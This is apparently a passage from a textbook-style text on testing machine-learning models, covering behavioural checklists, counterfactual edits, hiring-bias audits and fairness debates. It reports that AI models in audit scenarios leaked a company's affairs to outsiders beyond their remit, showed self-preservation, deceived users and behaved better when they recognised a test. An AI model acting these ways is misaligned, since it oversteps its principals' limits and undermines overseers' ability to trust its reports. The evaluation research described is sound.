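If the tester takes the expected outputs from reading B, a model that follows B passes all four rows and a model that follows A fails all four. But a model that never removes anything passes three. The tester should therefore add rows on which the readings agree, such as insults that contain swear words and friendly comments without them, to check whether the model can do the task at all.

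The type of test also depends on the reading. Adding a swear word to a friendly comment is an invariance test under reading B, because the comment still attacks nobody, but under reading A the model should now remove the comment.

### Results that fit neither reading

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a suite of this kind, *HateCheck*, for models that detect hate speech. They collected 59 candidate rows from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees said that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it, so the suite includes rows that test for this. The final version has 3,728 cases in 29 rows, 11 of which consist of comments that resemble hate speech but are not hateful.

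The table shows how often three models agreed with the labels on the rows closest to the four above. The first is a BERT model trained on labelled tweets. The other two, Perspective and SiftNinja, were commercial moderation services, which Röttger and colleagues tested around the end of 2020.

| HateCheck row | Label | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 39.5% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
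| Threats such as "We should get rid of" a group | Hateful | 91.4% | 100% | 2.1% |
| Quoted hate that the writer condemns | Not hateful | 26.6% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Profanity that is not hateful | Not hateful | 99.0% | 98.0% | 100% |

Perspective passed the rows for threats and profanity but failed the other two, a pattern that fits neither reading A nor reading B. It better fits a third reading, which is to remove any comment that contains a slur or a hostile phrase about a group, whatever the writer means by it. Another row supports this reading, since Perspective was right on only 3.8% of sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die", where the negation reverses the meaning of a hostile phrase.

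SiftNinja missed nearly all the threats but flagged most of the reclaimed slurs, which is roughly what reading A predicts if the list contains slurs but not swear words. Its high scores on the other two rows are less informative, because it flagged only 9% of all the hateful comments and may have passed by flagging very little.

Even a single row can mix different behaviours. The BERT model scored 39.5% on reclaimed slurs, a row that tested five words. It was right 89.5% of the time for one word, 100% for another and 0% for the other three. With a different selection of slurs, the row could have had almost any score. Testers should look at the results for each word before concluding that a model partly understands reclaimed slurs.

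### When testers disagree about the answer

Writing an expected output commits the tester to one reading of the goal. HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one, so it labels "I will hurt you" as "not hateful". Perspective gave the same label to 84.6% of abusive comments aimed at individuals. A forum that wants to remove attacks on anyone would count those labels as errors.

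Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators check each case, and at least four agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the cases. The researchers removed the rest, along with other cases from the same templates. They had already left out humour, because their interviewees and earlier research did not agree on when a joke is hateful. Leaving out disputed cases makes sense for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but those cases may be the most useful for finding out which reading a model has learned.

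Suppose three of five testers would keep comments with reclaimed slurs and two would remove them, and the model removes 90%. Its pass rate is 10% if the comments should be kept and 90% if they should be removed. Averaging over the testers gives 42%, which does not describe the model under either reading. Testers should instead record every expected output with the reason for it, and report both pass rates. Testers may also be unsure, so the auditing tool in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) has a "Not sure" option, which an earlier version lacked.

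### Having a language model suggest tests

That earlier version was AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) presented in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*. It divides the work between a language model, which writes tests quickly but often gets the expected output wrong, and a person, who writes slowly but can easily spot a bad test. The process has four steps:

1. The person starts a topic with a few tests, which the target model may already pass.
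2. The language model receives several of these and writes dozens of similar ones.
3. AdaTest runs them on the target model and sorts them by how badly it fails.
4. The person looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and groups them into topics. The next round starts from these.

Over several rounds, the tests get closer to the model's weaknesses. One participant began with "This is not good", which a sentiment model correctly rated as having no chance of being positive. Three suggestions later, the participant had reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model wrongly rated as 94% likely to be positive.

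Ten people with a background in machine learning tested a sentiment model and a text-completion model with both AdaTest and CheckList, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Twenty-four people without technical training looked for harmless political comments that Perspective labelled toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a tool for writing tests by hand, but they always used the manual tool first, so practice may explain part of the difference.

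Half of these 24 people described themselves as progressive and half as conservative, and each wrote comments from both perspectives. The researchers then asked other people who held each perspective whether they could imagine posting the comments written from it. They said yes about twice as often when the writer also held that perspective. A tester who guesses what another group considers acceptable may therefore write many invalid tests. This is a risk for checklist rows such as reclaimed slurs.

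### Generated suites for conversational models

The behaviour of a chatbot or an agent that can use tools may depend on a long interaction, so a single comment and a label are not enough to test it. Anthropic's tool *Petri* (2025) generates the interaction from a "seed instruction", in which a researcher describes a scenario. One language model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates any tools, and another, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.

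Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 2,775 scores for each model tested. In some scenarios, the tested model worked inside a fictional company and came across evidence of wrongdoing. Some models reported the company to outsiders, and a few did so even when the documents described something harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

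The clean-water scenario is a disputed input. "Report serious harm" and "act as the hero of a story about a cover-up" both predict a report when the company dumps poison, but only the second predicts one when it dumps clean water. Models did report harmless acts less often, so real wrongdoing made a difference, but the results suggest that they were also responding to how the story was told.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. The tool writes scenarios from a description of the behaviour, runs them and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. The researchers released results on 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and encouraging users' delusions.

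To check Bloom, researchers instructed models to behave in ten unusual ways, such as flattering users, and compared them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The tenth was self-promotion, where the ordinary model already promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. The best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, but the researchers had refined the judge instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes.

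The choice of models inside the tool also affects the result. One of the ten behaviours was becoming increasingly cheerful during a conversation. The version with the instruction scored about one point higher than the ordinary one when GPT-5 ran the scenarios, and about six points higher when other models did. The score can therefore be low because the auditor failed to bring out the behaviour, so Gupta and colleagues advise publishing the full configuration with every result.

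Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, although they could produce variations on a person's idea. A model-generated suite can therefore contain thousands of conversations and still test only the distinctions its designers thought of.

### How checklists fail

#### The wording of the tests

HateCheck's row of threats has 140 cases, which is what 20 templates would produce when filled with the names of seven groups. If a model ignores which group a sentence names, the row contains only 20 independent cases. The lower end of the Wilson interval for a perfect score is then 84%, compared with 97% for 140 independent cases. Reporting the number of templates beside the number of cases lets readers see this.

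Templates can also miss failures that depend on small differences in wording. Microsoft's sentiment model had failed only 4% of CheckList's tests of clearly positive sentences, but participants in the AdaTest study found many more failures on the same topic. For instance, the model classified "I really liked this place" correctly but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral.

Generated conversations have telltale wording. In Anthropic's analysis, Petri's simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often as people in real chats. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced rewritten scenarios and a filter for implausible messages, which reduced signs that Claude models had recognised the test by a median of 47.3%. But the changes also hid some opportunities for bad behaviour so well that models apparently missed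 them, so a better score did not always mean better judgement. The third version came out in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). According to Anthropic, an add-on can now run tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use.

#### Training on the suite

If developers train a model on failed tests, passing those tests no longer shows which rule it follows. In an example from Ribeiro and Lundberg, a sentiment model labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After training on the failed cases, it passed them, but it also labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. It had apparently learned that comments about immigration are neutral, a rule that fitted every case in the training set.

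A suite can also enter training data by accident once it is public. Developers should therefore keep some rows private, and after each fix someone should write new tests on which the intended rule and the likely shortcut disagree. It also helps to run a different kind of test. When Anthropic used AI agents to develop training methods that improved safety benchmark scores, it also ran a separate evaluation, Petri, on the resulting models. The best method still did better on Petri, but Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

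#### Missing rows

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents of the English examples. Even a perfect score in a language that does have reclaimed slurs would therefore not show how the model treats them.

Rows can also be so broad that testers cover the right topic but miss whole areas of it. After researchers had used AdaTest to find and fix a model's faults, the method in *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) found about five further kinds of failure within each concept.

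#### Pass rates mistaken for coverage

The commercial sentiment models in the CheckList study passed every fairness test of the form "I am a black woman", correctly classifying the sentences as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this did not show that the models were fair. Ribeiro and Lundberg later used such tests as a starting point for AdaTest, and the first round of suggestions showed that Microsoft's model classified "I am a racial minority" as negative.

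An overall pass rate also depends on how many tests of each kind the suite contains. If a suite has 200 scenarios and a model deceives users only in 10 of the 20 that give it a reason to, its deception rate is 5%. Adding 200 unrelated scenarios would halve that rate even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic therefore treats Petri's scores as useful for comparing models but not as absolute rates.

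If a model has written rules to follow, testers can measure coverage against those rules. *AdaT²* (2026), a test generator for conversational agents, counts how many explicit boundaries its tests cover and on which sides. For example, if a shop accepts returns for 30 days, the suite should test returns on day 30 and day 31. This count leaves out any rule the shop expects the agent to follow but never wrote down.

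## Changing one feature of an input and comparing the outputs

A written test shows whether a model gives the expected output, but often not why. A moderation model that removes a comment containing a reclaimed slur may be responding to the slur, the informal style or the subject. The two inputs in a counterfactual pair differ in only one of these features, so a difference between the outputs probably comes from that feature.

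### Two edits that separate two readings

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a classifier labels photographs by the animal (reading A) or by the background (reading B). They start with a photograph of a cow on grass, which the classifier labels "cow". Replacing the cow with a camel and keeping the grass changes the correct label under A but not under B. Keeping the cow and replacing the grass with sand instead has the opposite effect.

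| | Still "cow" after the background changes | "Camel" after the background changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Camel" after the animal changes | The model follows reading A | The model needs both features to answer "cow", or reacts to any edit |
| Still "cow" after the animal changes | Either feature is enough for "cow", or the model uses something else | The model follows reading B |

Two further edits can resolve the unclear cells. If the classifier still labels a camel on sand "cow", it must be using something else, such as a fence. If its label changes when the evaluator replaces one patch of grass with another, it is probably reacting to traces of the editing. One photograph can be unusual, so evaluators repeat the edits on many photographs and report the share in each cell.

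The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the two edits as separate procedures. In the first, evaluators alter the task cue, which is the feature that the model should use, in every test input and score the model against the original labels. Accuracy should then fall, and if it doesn't, the model relies on something else. In the second, they alter the bias cue, which is the feature that the model may be using instead. Accuracy should then stay the same, and a large drop means that the model relies on that cue. Only the second procedure identifies what the model is using. For example, to find out whether a model recognises skateboards by the people riding them, evaluators can erase the riders and check whether the score for "skateboard" falls.

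Altering only the bias cue, as invariance tests do, is risky because a classifier that labels every photograph a cow would pass every test.

If the output is a number, evaluators can also detect changes too small to alter a decision. *DynaCF* (2026) does this for reward models, which score answers so that developers can train language models to write better ones. A reward model should give the more helpful answer a higher score, but it may have learned to favour the longer or more neatly formatted one. The method rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise features such as formatting, length or tone while keeping its content, and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. It then measures how much the gap between the two scores changes and whether the preference reverses. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 as a bulleted list and 1.6 as plain prose, and the rejected answer scores 1.5. The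 preference stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, so most of it came from the bullets.

### Contrast sets

Small changes of wording can reverse the right answer or leave it unchanged, so editing text often takes an expert. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers make contrast sets by editing examples from ten datasets that the researchers knew well and in most cases had created. A contrast set is a group of inputs that closely resemble one test example but usually have a different right answer. For instance, one researcher changed a few phrases in a film review so that it said the jokes worked and the audience cared.

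A model is consistent on a contrast set if it gets the original and every edited version right. This is much stricter than average accuracy. A model that ignores the edited feature and gives the same answer to both inputs in every pair can be right half the time, but its consistency is zero.

| Task | Score on original examples | Score on edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a film review is positive | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
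| Deciding whether a sentence about two photographs is true | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Deciding which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The last row shows most clearly how contrast sets can reveal a wrong reading. The final phrase describes the talks in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and the demanding in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The tested model seldom changed its answer when the phrase changed. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it was choosing whichever of "demanded" and "talks" had the stronger association with "with". That rule works for many sentences, and the same kind of model had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark.

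Edited examples might be harder, so the researchers also tested people who had not written them. On film reviews, people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so difficulty does not explain the model's drop of nearly 10 points. On a dataset about which person or thing a passage refers to, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1, so difficulty may explain part of the model's drop.

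Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples, although edits for the last task in the table took about 15 minutes each. The researchers wrote them without looking at a model's answers, to avoid tailoring the set to one model's weaknesses. They caution that a contrast set can show that a model has learned the wrong rule but cannot confirm that it has learned the right one, because nobody can write every nearby input.

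### Counting the decisions that flip

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 résumés to a hiring model twice, once with each of two names. The model makes the same decision both times for 940 of them. In b = 45 pairs it accepts only the version with the first name, and in c = 15 pairs only the version with the second. The effect of the name is

(b − c) / n = (45 − 15) / 1,000 = 3 percentage points.

If the name had no systematic effect, the 60 flips would be equally likely to go either way, so about 30 would favour each name. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

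χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 60 = 15.

The probability of getting a value of 15 or more by chance is about 0.0001. A more cautious version subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 14.0 and a p-value of about 0.0002. With only a few flips, an exact binomial test is better. If 8 decisions flip one way and 2 the other, the exact p-value is 0.11.

Pairing makes the test far more sensitive because it removes the differences between résumés that could hide the effect of the name. If the evaluator had instead sent 1,000 résumés with one name and 1,000 different résumés with the other, and the model had accepted about half, a gap of 3 percentage points between their acceptance rates would have had a p-value of about 0.18.

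The effect can also hide flips that cancel out. If 300 of 1,000 decisions flip each way, the effect and McNemar's statistic are both zero, although 60% of the decisions changed. Evaluators should therefore report both counts. They should also send some inputs twice unchanged, because many language models give varying answers and some flips would happen without any edit.

#### Testing many features

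An evaluator who tests many features has to correct for chance findings, as when comparing many groups. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The effect of the name is still significant at the threshold for 50 features (0.001), but not at the threshold for 1,000 (0.00005). Even if none of the 1,000 features mattered and the tests were independent, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one had a p-value of 0.0001 or lower.

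The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the result would count as significant among 1,000 features if at least two others had smaller p-values. One can also screen all the features on one set of inputs and test the best 20 on new ones, where the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025. Correcting for the number of features tested matters most when software generates the list of features to edit, since the list can easily run to thousands.

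These tests assume that the pairs are independent. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 job postings, and decisions about the same posting may be similar. The paper therefore calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole postings instead of single pairs. This barely changed the paper's conclusions, but it could matter a lot when an evaluator makes thousands of pairs from a dozen originals.

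### Hiring decisions by language models

Social scientists have long sent employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and researchers now test language models the same way. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used 111 real résumés from information technology. They varied the name and pronouns on each résumé to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, then asked models whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the main results are averages over the four.

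With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real recruiter might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the details for Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o when they answered only yes or no. The largest gap across the main experiments was 12 points, and whenever gaps appeared, the models favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

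The effect of the context was hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but removing them made little difference.

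Part of the increase may come from differences in acceptance rates. In the simple setting, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants, which left few cases close enough for a name to change the decision. In the realistic setting, Mistral accepted only 40%. The same preference may therefore be present in both settings but affect decisions only when the model is more selective. Evaluators should test at roughly the acceptance rate they expect in real use.

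The models' explanations did not reveal the effect. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic details changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one version of a résumé, citing the applicant's long experience, and rejected another version, saying that the experience was mostly military. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that the name affected the decision.

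The confidence intervals may be somewhat too narrow. The formula for combining the four instructions treats their results as independent, although all four used the same résumés.

#### Newer results

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants each, using real US job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the applicant with a distinctively White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a distinctively Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with large American employers found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. No model released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two of the smaller gaps, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 models. The claim that the direction changed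 between generations is based on a single model from 2023.

The most recent study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found even less difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They paired 40 names with artificial profiles, 12 each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked the models to rate applicants, accept or reject them, or rank four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. In hiring, the difference in shortlisting between Black and White names was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

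A result like this is convincing only if the test could have detected a real effect. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to some of the rankings. When they added a difference of 0.50 positions, they estimated it at 0.48. When they added 0.10, they estimated it at 0.08, but the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the test could not reliably detect effects that small.

These results are compatible with those of Karvonen and Marks. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and the job postings in the other 2026 study gave only the firm, title, location and date. Large gaps had appeared in 2025 with long company descriptions and a strict limit on how many applicants to accept, but neither study tested newer models under conditions like these.

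### Edits that spoil the comparison

#### Other features change too

A name can suggest social class or foreign origin as well as race, so swapping names can change more than the feature being tested. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using many names for each group and checking that the result does not depend on any one of them. They can also vary only the unwanted feature, for example by comparing White names that suggest different social classes. If that changes as many decisions as swapping names between races, race may not be the explanation.

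Karvonen and Marks faced the same difficulty when they replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network. They compared two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same cities and have broadly similar academic standing. The open models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, but Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also indicates prestige and academic focus. They used a separate set of examples to find patterns of activity inside the models that were associated with race. Neutralising these patterns greatly reduced the gap between colleges, which is their best evidence that race mattered.

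An evaluator can edit inputs correctly but compare the wrong ones. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, which used reworded instructions, applications with Black names seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower than those with White names. But the two groups of names were on different applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points. Before interpreting a gap, evaluators should check that every version of the edited feature appears equally often with every original input.

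#### The edited input is unlikely

A cow pasted onto sand may have hard edges or shadows that point the wrong way, and a model may react to these instead of the sand. The choice of editing technique can reduce this problem. For example, to test whether a classifier uses texture or shape, an evaluator can either paste a new texture over an object or restyle the whole image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that restyling looks less abrupt.

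Evaluators can check their edits by mixing edited and original inputs, then asking people to label each one and guess whether it was edited. If people label the edited inputs less accurately or spot them easily, the edit needs improving. Evaluators can also edit both members of a pair in the same way, for example by pasting the cow onto new grass as well as onto sand. Similarly, hiring studies take a résumé with no name and add a different name to each copy, so neither version is the original.

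#### The model recognises the test

When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. A tie between otherwise identical applications is therefore weak evidence that a model would treat the applicants fairly in an ordinary ranking, where other details also differ.

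The researchers therefore disguised the comparison by using applications of different quality. Across the whole set, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and each position in the list, so they could still estimate the effect of race. The models never ranked these applicants as tied. The researchers also found that being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference in the rankings. An evaluator who always listed one group first could easily have mistaken this order effect for demographic bias.

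To check whether the disguise worked, the researchers showed each model its earlier request in a separate session and asked what the request was for. When models answered in their own words, they described 89% of the obvious comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones. When given multiple-choice answers, they chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised comparisons, but also for 74% of similar sets with no demographic difference. The options evidently prompted that choice, so evaluators should ask an open question first. Even then, a model's answer may not show what influenced its original decision.

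Sending each version in a separate request also prevents the model from comparing them, but other parts of the prompt can still reveal the test. Karvonen and Marks's instructions against discrimination revealed that race and gender mattered to whoever wrote the prompt. Evaluators should either include such an instruction only if the real system will use it, or run the test with and without it.

### Counterfactual fairness

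Editing a name leaves the rest of a résumé as it was. But if the applicant had belonged to another group, their schooling and work history might have been different too. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the group, X the person's other recorded features, U the background factors that the group does not affect, and Ŷ the decision. For someone with A = a and X = x, the definition requires that for every outcome y and every other group a′,

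P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a).

To apply it, an evaluator needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. The evaluator uses the person's record to estimate U, changes A, recalculates every feature that A affects, and gives the new features to the decision system.

Suppose that in a causal model, poorer schooling lowers the test scores of everyone in group 2 by 5 points. A law school rejects applicants who score below 152, and an applicant in group 2 scored 150. According to the causal model, the same applicant would have scored 155 in group 1.

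| Admission rule | Actual applicant (group 2, score 150) | Only the group label edited (group 1, score 150) | Causal counterfactual (group 1, score 155) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit at 152 or above, ignoring group | Reject | Reject | Admit |
| Add 5 points for group 2, then admit at 152 or above | Admit | Reject | Admit |

The first rule passes only the simple edit test, and the second passes only the test of counterfactual fairness. The tests fit different readings of "treat applicants the same whatever their group". The simple edit fits the reading that identical records should get identical decisions, while counterfactual fairness fits the reading that the group should not affect the decision by any route, including schooling.

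The result also depends on the causal model. If the disadvantage were 1 point instead of 5, the counterfactual score would be 151 and the first rule would treat this applicant fairly. Test scores alone cannot show how large the disadvantage is, so someone has to justify the figure with outside evidence. A simple edit doesn't need this figure, but it cannot detect unfairness that group membership has already caused in the rest of the record.

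### Whether race or sex can change alone

Some scholars reject the idea that anyone could change a person's race or sex and leave everything else the same. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that the problem is theoretical, whereas the usual worry is the practical one that nobody can change a driver's race in the middle of a traffic stop. On her view, anyone who treats race as something researchers could change while keeping people otherwise identical misunderstands what race is and why racial discrimination is wrong.

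Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a similar objection to the kind of causal model that counterfactual fairness requires. Such models assume modularity, meaning that one causal path can be changed without changing the others. A model with a variable for sex therefore assumes that sex is a separate trait that causes social outcomes, and that it would keep its meaning if those effects changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status.

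Changing the name from Emily to Greg on a résumé with a five-year break to raise children may change what the break means to an employer, because people have different expectations of mothers and fathers. The edit changes only one word, but on Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view the new résumé does not describe the same person with a different sex.

Weinberger replies in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that many experiments change a signal through which race influences a decision, such as a name, rather than trying to change race itself. Researchers can change a name and measure the response, whatever race turns out to be. Weinberger accepts that deciding whether something counts as a signal of race depends partly on social facts and on views about discrimination.

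The critics do not reject every such test either. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* accepts that discrimination can be tested empirically, but argues that each test relies on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and that researchers seldom state these theories. Both sides therefore agree that data alone cannot determine whether a response to a name is racial discrimination.

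Weinberger's reply is largely sufficient for finding out which reading a model has learned. If changing only the name alters the decisions, the model does not judge applicants by their qualifications alone, and an evaluator can establish this without a theory of race. But the evaluator should describe the result as a response to particular names, not as the effect of race. The distinction matters even more when changing the name has no effect, because a model that ignores names may still respond to dialect, a college or a career break.

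## Deciding whether a gap shows a different reading or has another cause

A model can do worse on some inputs than on others without having learned the wrong reading. The table lists six causes that can produce the same gap.

| Cause | What it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce training data | Errors go in no consistent direction and change when the model is retrained | Add training data from the slice and see whether the error falls |
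| Noisy labels | Careful annotators often disagree with the recorded labels | Relabel a random sample |
| Harder cases | Experts with the same information also do worse | Compare the model with experts |
| Different base rates | The gap depends on the metric and shrinks when similar people are compared | Reweight the data so that the groups match |
| Selection of who appears in the data | Results change when the missing people are included | Find out how cases entered the data, and collect outcomes for some that did not |
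| A different reading | Errors match the output that the other reading requires | Score the disputed inputs, then edit the feature in question |

These causes can combine. For example, a model may have learned the wrong reading precisely because its training data contained too few disputed inputs.

### The direction of the errors

Suppose a model is meant to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays (reading A), but an evaluator suspects that it detects chest drains (reading B). On 200 disputed X-rays, where the two readings give opposite yes-or-no answers, the model's answers match reading B 170 times. Guessing would match B about 100 times, typically varying by about 7, so it would be very unlikely to produce 170 matches. The Wilson interval for the model's rate of matching B runs from 79% to 89%.

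Unfamiliar or difficult inputs tend to make a model guess, so they do not easily explain a result this far beyond 50%. But a general tendency to give one answer can. If 170 of the X-rays show a collapsed lung without a drain, reading B requires "no" on those 170 and "yes" on the other 30. A model that always answers "no" would match B on 170 X-rays without detecting drains. The evaluator should therefore use 100 X-rays of each kind and report the results separately. A model that always gives the same answer would then match B on only 100 of the 200.

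The evaluator should also check the model's accuracy on the inputs where the two readings agree. If it is 98%, a model that followed B equally reliably would give B's answer in about 196 of the 200 disputed cases. A result of 170 suggests that the model also uses other information, or that it follows a third rule that often gives the same answer as B.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment around two rules and found a third. They trained 270 small neural networks to classify strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every false string failed both tests. A network could therefore classify the training strings perfectly by either counting the brackets or checking the nesting. Every network reached at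 least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

On disputed strings, which had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting, most networks followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule. A small cluster instead answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. This rule agrees with counting on some disputed strings and with nesting on the others, so the total score would have looked like a mixture of the two expected rules. These networks can't have relied on it for ordinary strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. A model may therefore follow a rule on disputed inputs that it does not use elsewhere.

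### Adding data and checking labels

To test whether scarce data caused a gap, an evaluator can retrain the model with increasing amounts of data from the slice. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) describes how a group's error usually falls as the number of training examples n grows:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ.

Here α and β determine how far and how fast the error falls, and δ is the floor, the error that would remain however much data of the same kind was added. Suppose the error is 25% with 400 examples from the slice and β is 0.5. If the floor is 5%, the error falls to 15% with 1,600 examples and 10% with 6,400. If the floor is 20%, it falls only to 22.5% and then about 21%. A curve with no floor and a β of 0.1 would give about 22% and 19%, so a slow decline can look like a high floor unless the evaluator has a lot of data. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) adds that such forecasts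 assume the new data come from the same distribution as the old.

If a model clearly improves after training on new data from the slice, it may have only lacked practice, or the new data may have included disputed inputs that taught it the right reading. Suppose the collapsed-lung model does badly at one hospital. The evaluator could first add to the training data only X-rays from that hospital on which both readings agree. If the model then does better on the hospital's disputed X-rays, it was probably unfamiliar with the hospital's images. If it improves only after the evaluator adds disputed X-rays, a wrong reading is more likely.

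More data may also fail to help a scarce group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, varying one group's share of the data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. This made no difference to accuracy for some groups, but the fitted change for others was as large as 14 percentage points. X-rays with support devices made up less than 20% of the original training data, but the model did no better on them when their share increased.

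Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect depends on how differently the model represents the groups internally. If the representations largely overlap, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other. They prove a version of this for models in which only the last layer changes. A flat learning curve is therefore evidence against scarcity as the cause of the gap, but it does not show that the model has learned a wrong reading.

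Noisy labels can create a gap even when the model is equally good everywhere. Suppose it is wrong on 5% of cases, but 15% of the yes-or-no labels in one slice are also wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the recorded error rate in that slice is

0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 18.5%.

To check for label errors, annotators should relabel a random sample without seeing the old labels or the model's answers. The sample must include cases the model apparently got right, because correcting labels only where the model seems wrong can raise its score but never lower it. The annotators also need to know which reading to apply. If the original annotators treated every chest drain as a collapsed lung, their labels are not just noisy but consistently follow reading B.

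The training labels need checking too. In an experiment in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers changed 25% of one group's positive training labels to negative. Performance fell significantly only when the images made the groups easy to tell apart. Otherwise, the models mostly recovered by learning from the other group's correct labels. Because the false labels were all negative, they could make a model consistently miss positive cases. This is another reason to test disputed inputs in both directions.

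To find out whether the cases are simply harder, the evaluator can give experts the same information the model received. If the experts' performance drops on the slice by about as much as the model's, the inputs may not contain enough information. This is only a rough check, since a model may use details that experts overlook. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that researchers usually don't have the best possible classifier, so they often cannot measure unavoidable error directly.

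### Gaps that even the best model would have

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is a commonly used but unreliable sign of fairness, even when the data represent the population well. They consider an ideal model that gives each person the true probability of the outcome, given the recorded features. Even this model will usually perform differently across groups if the groups differ in those features or in how common the outcome is.

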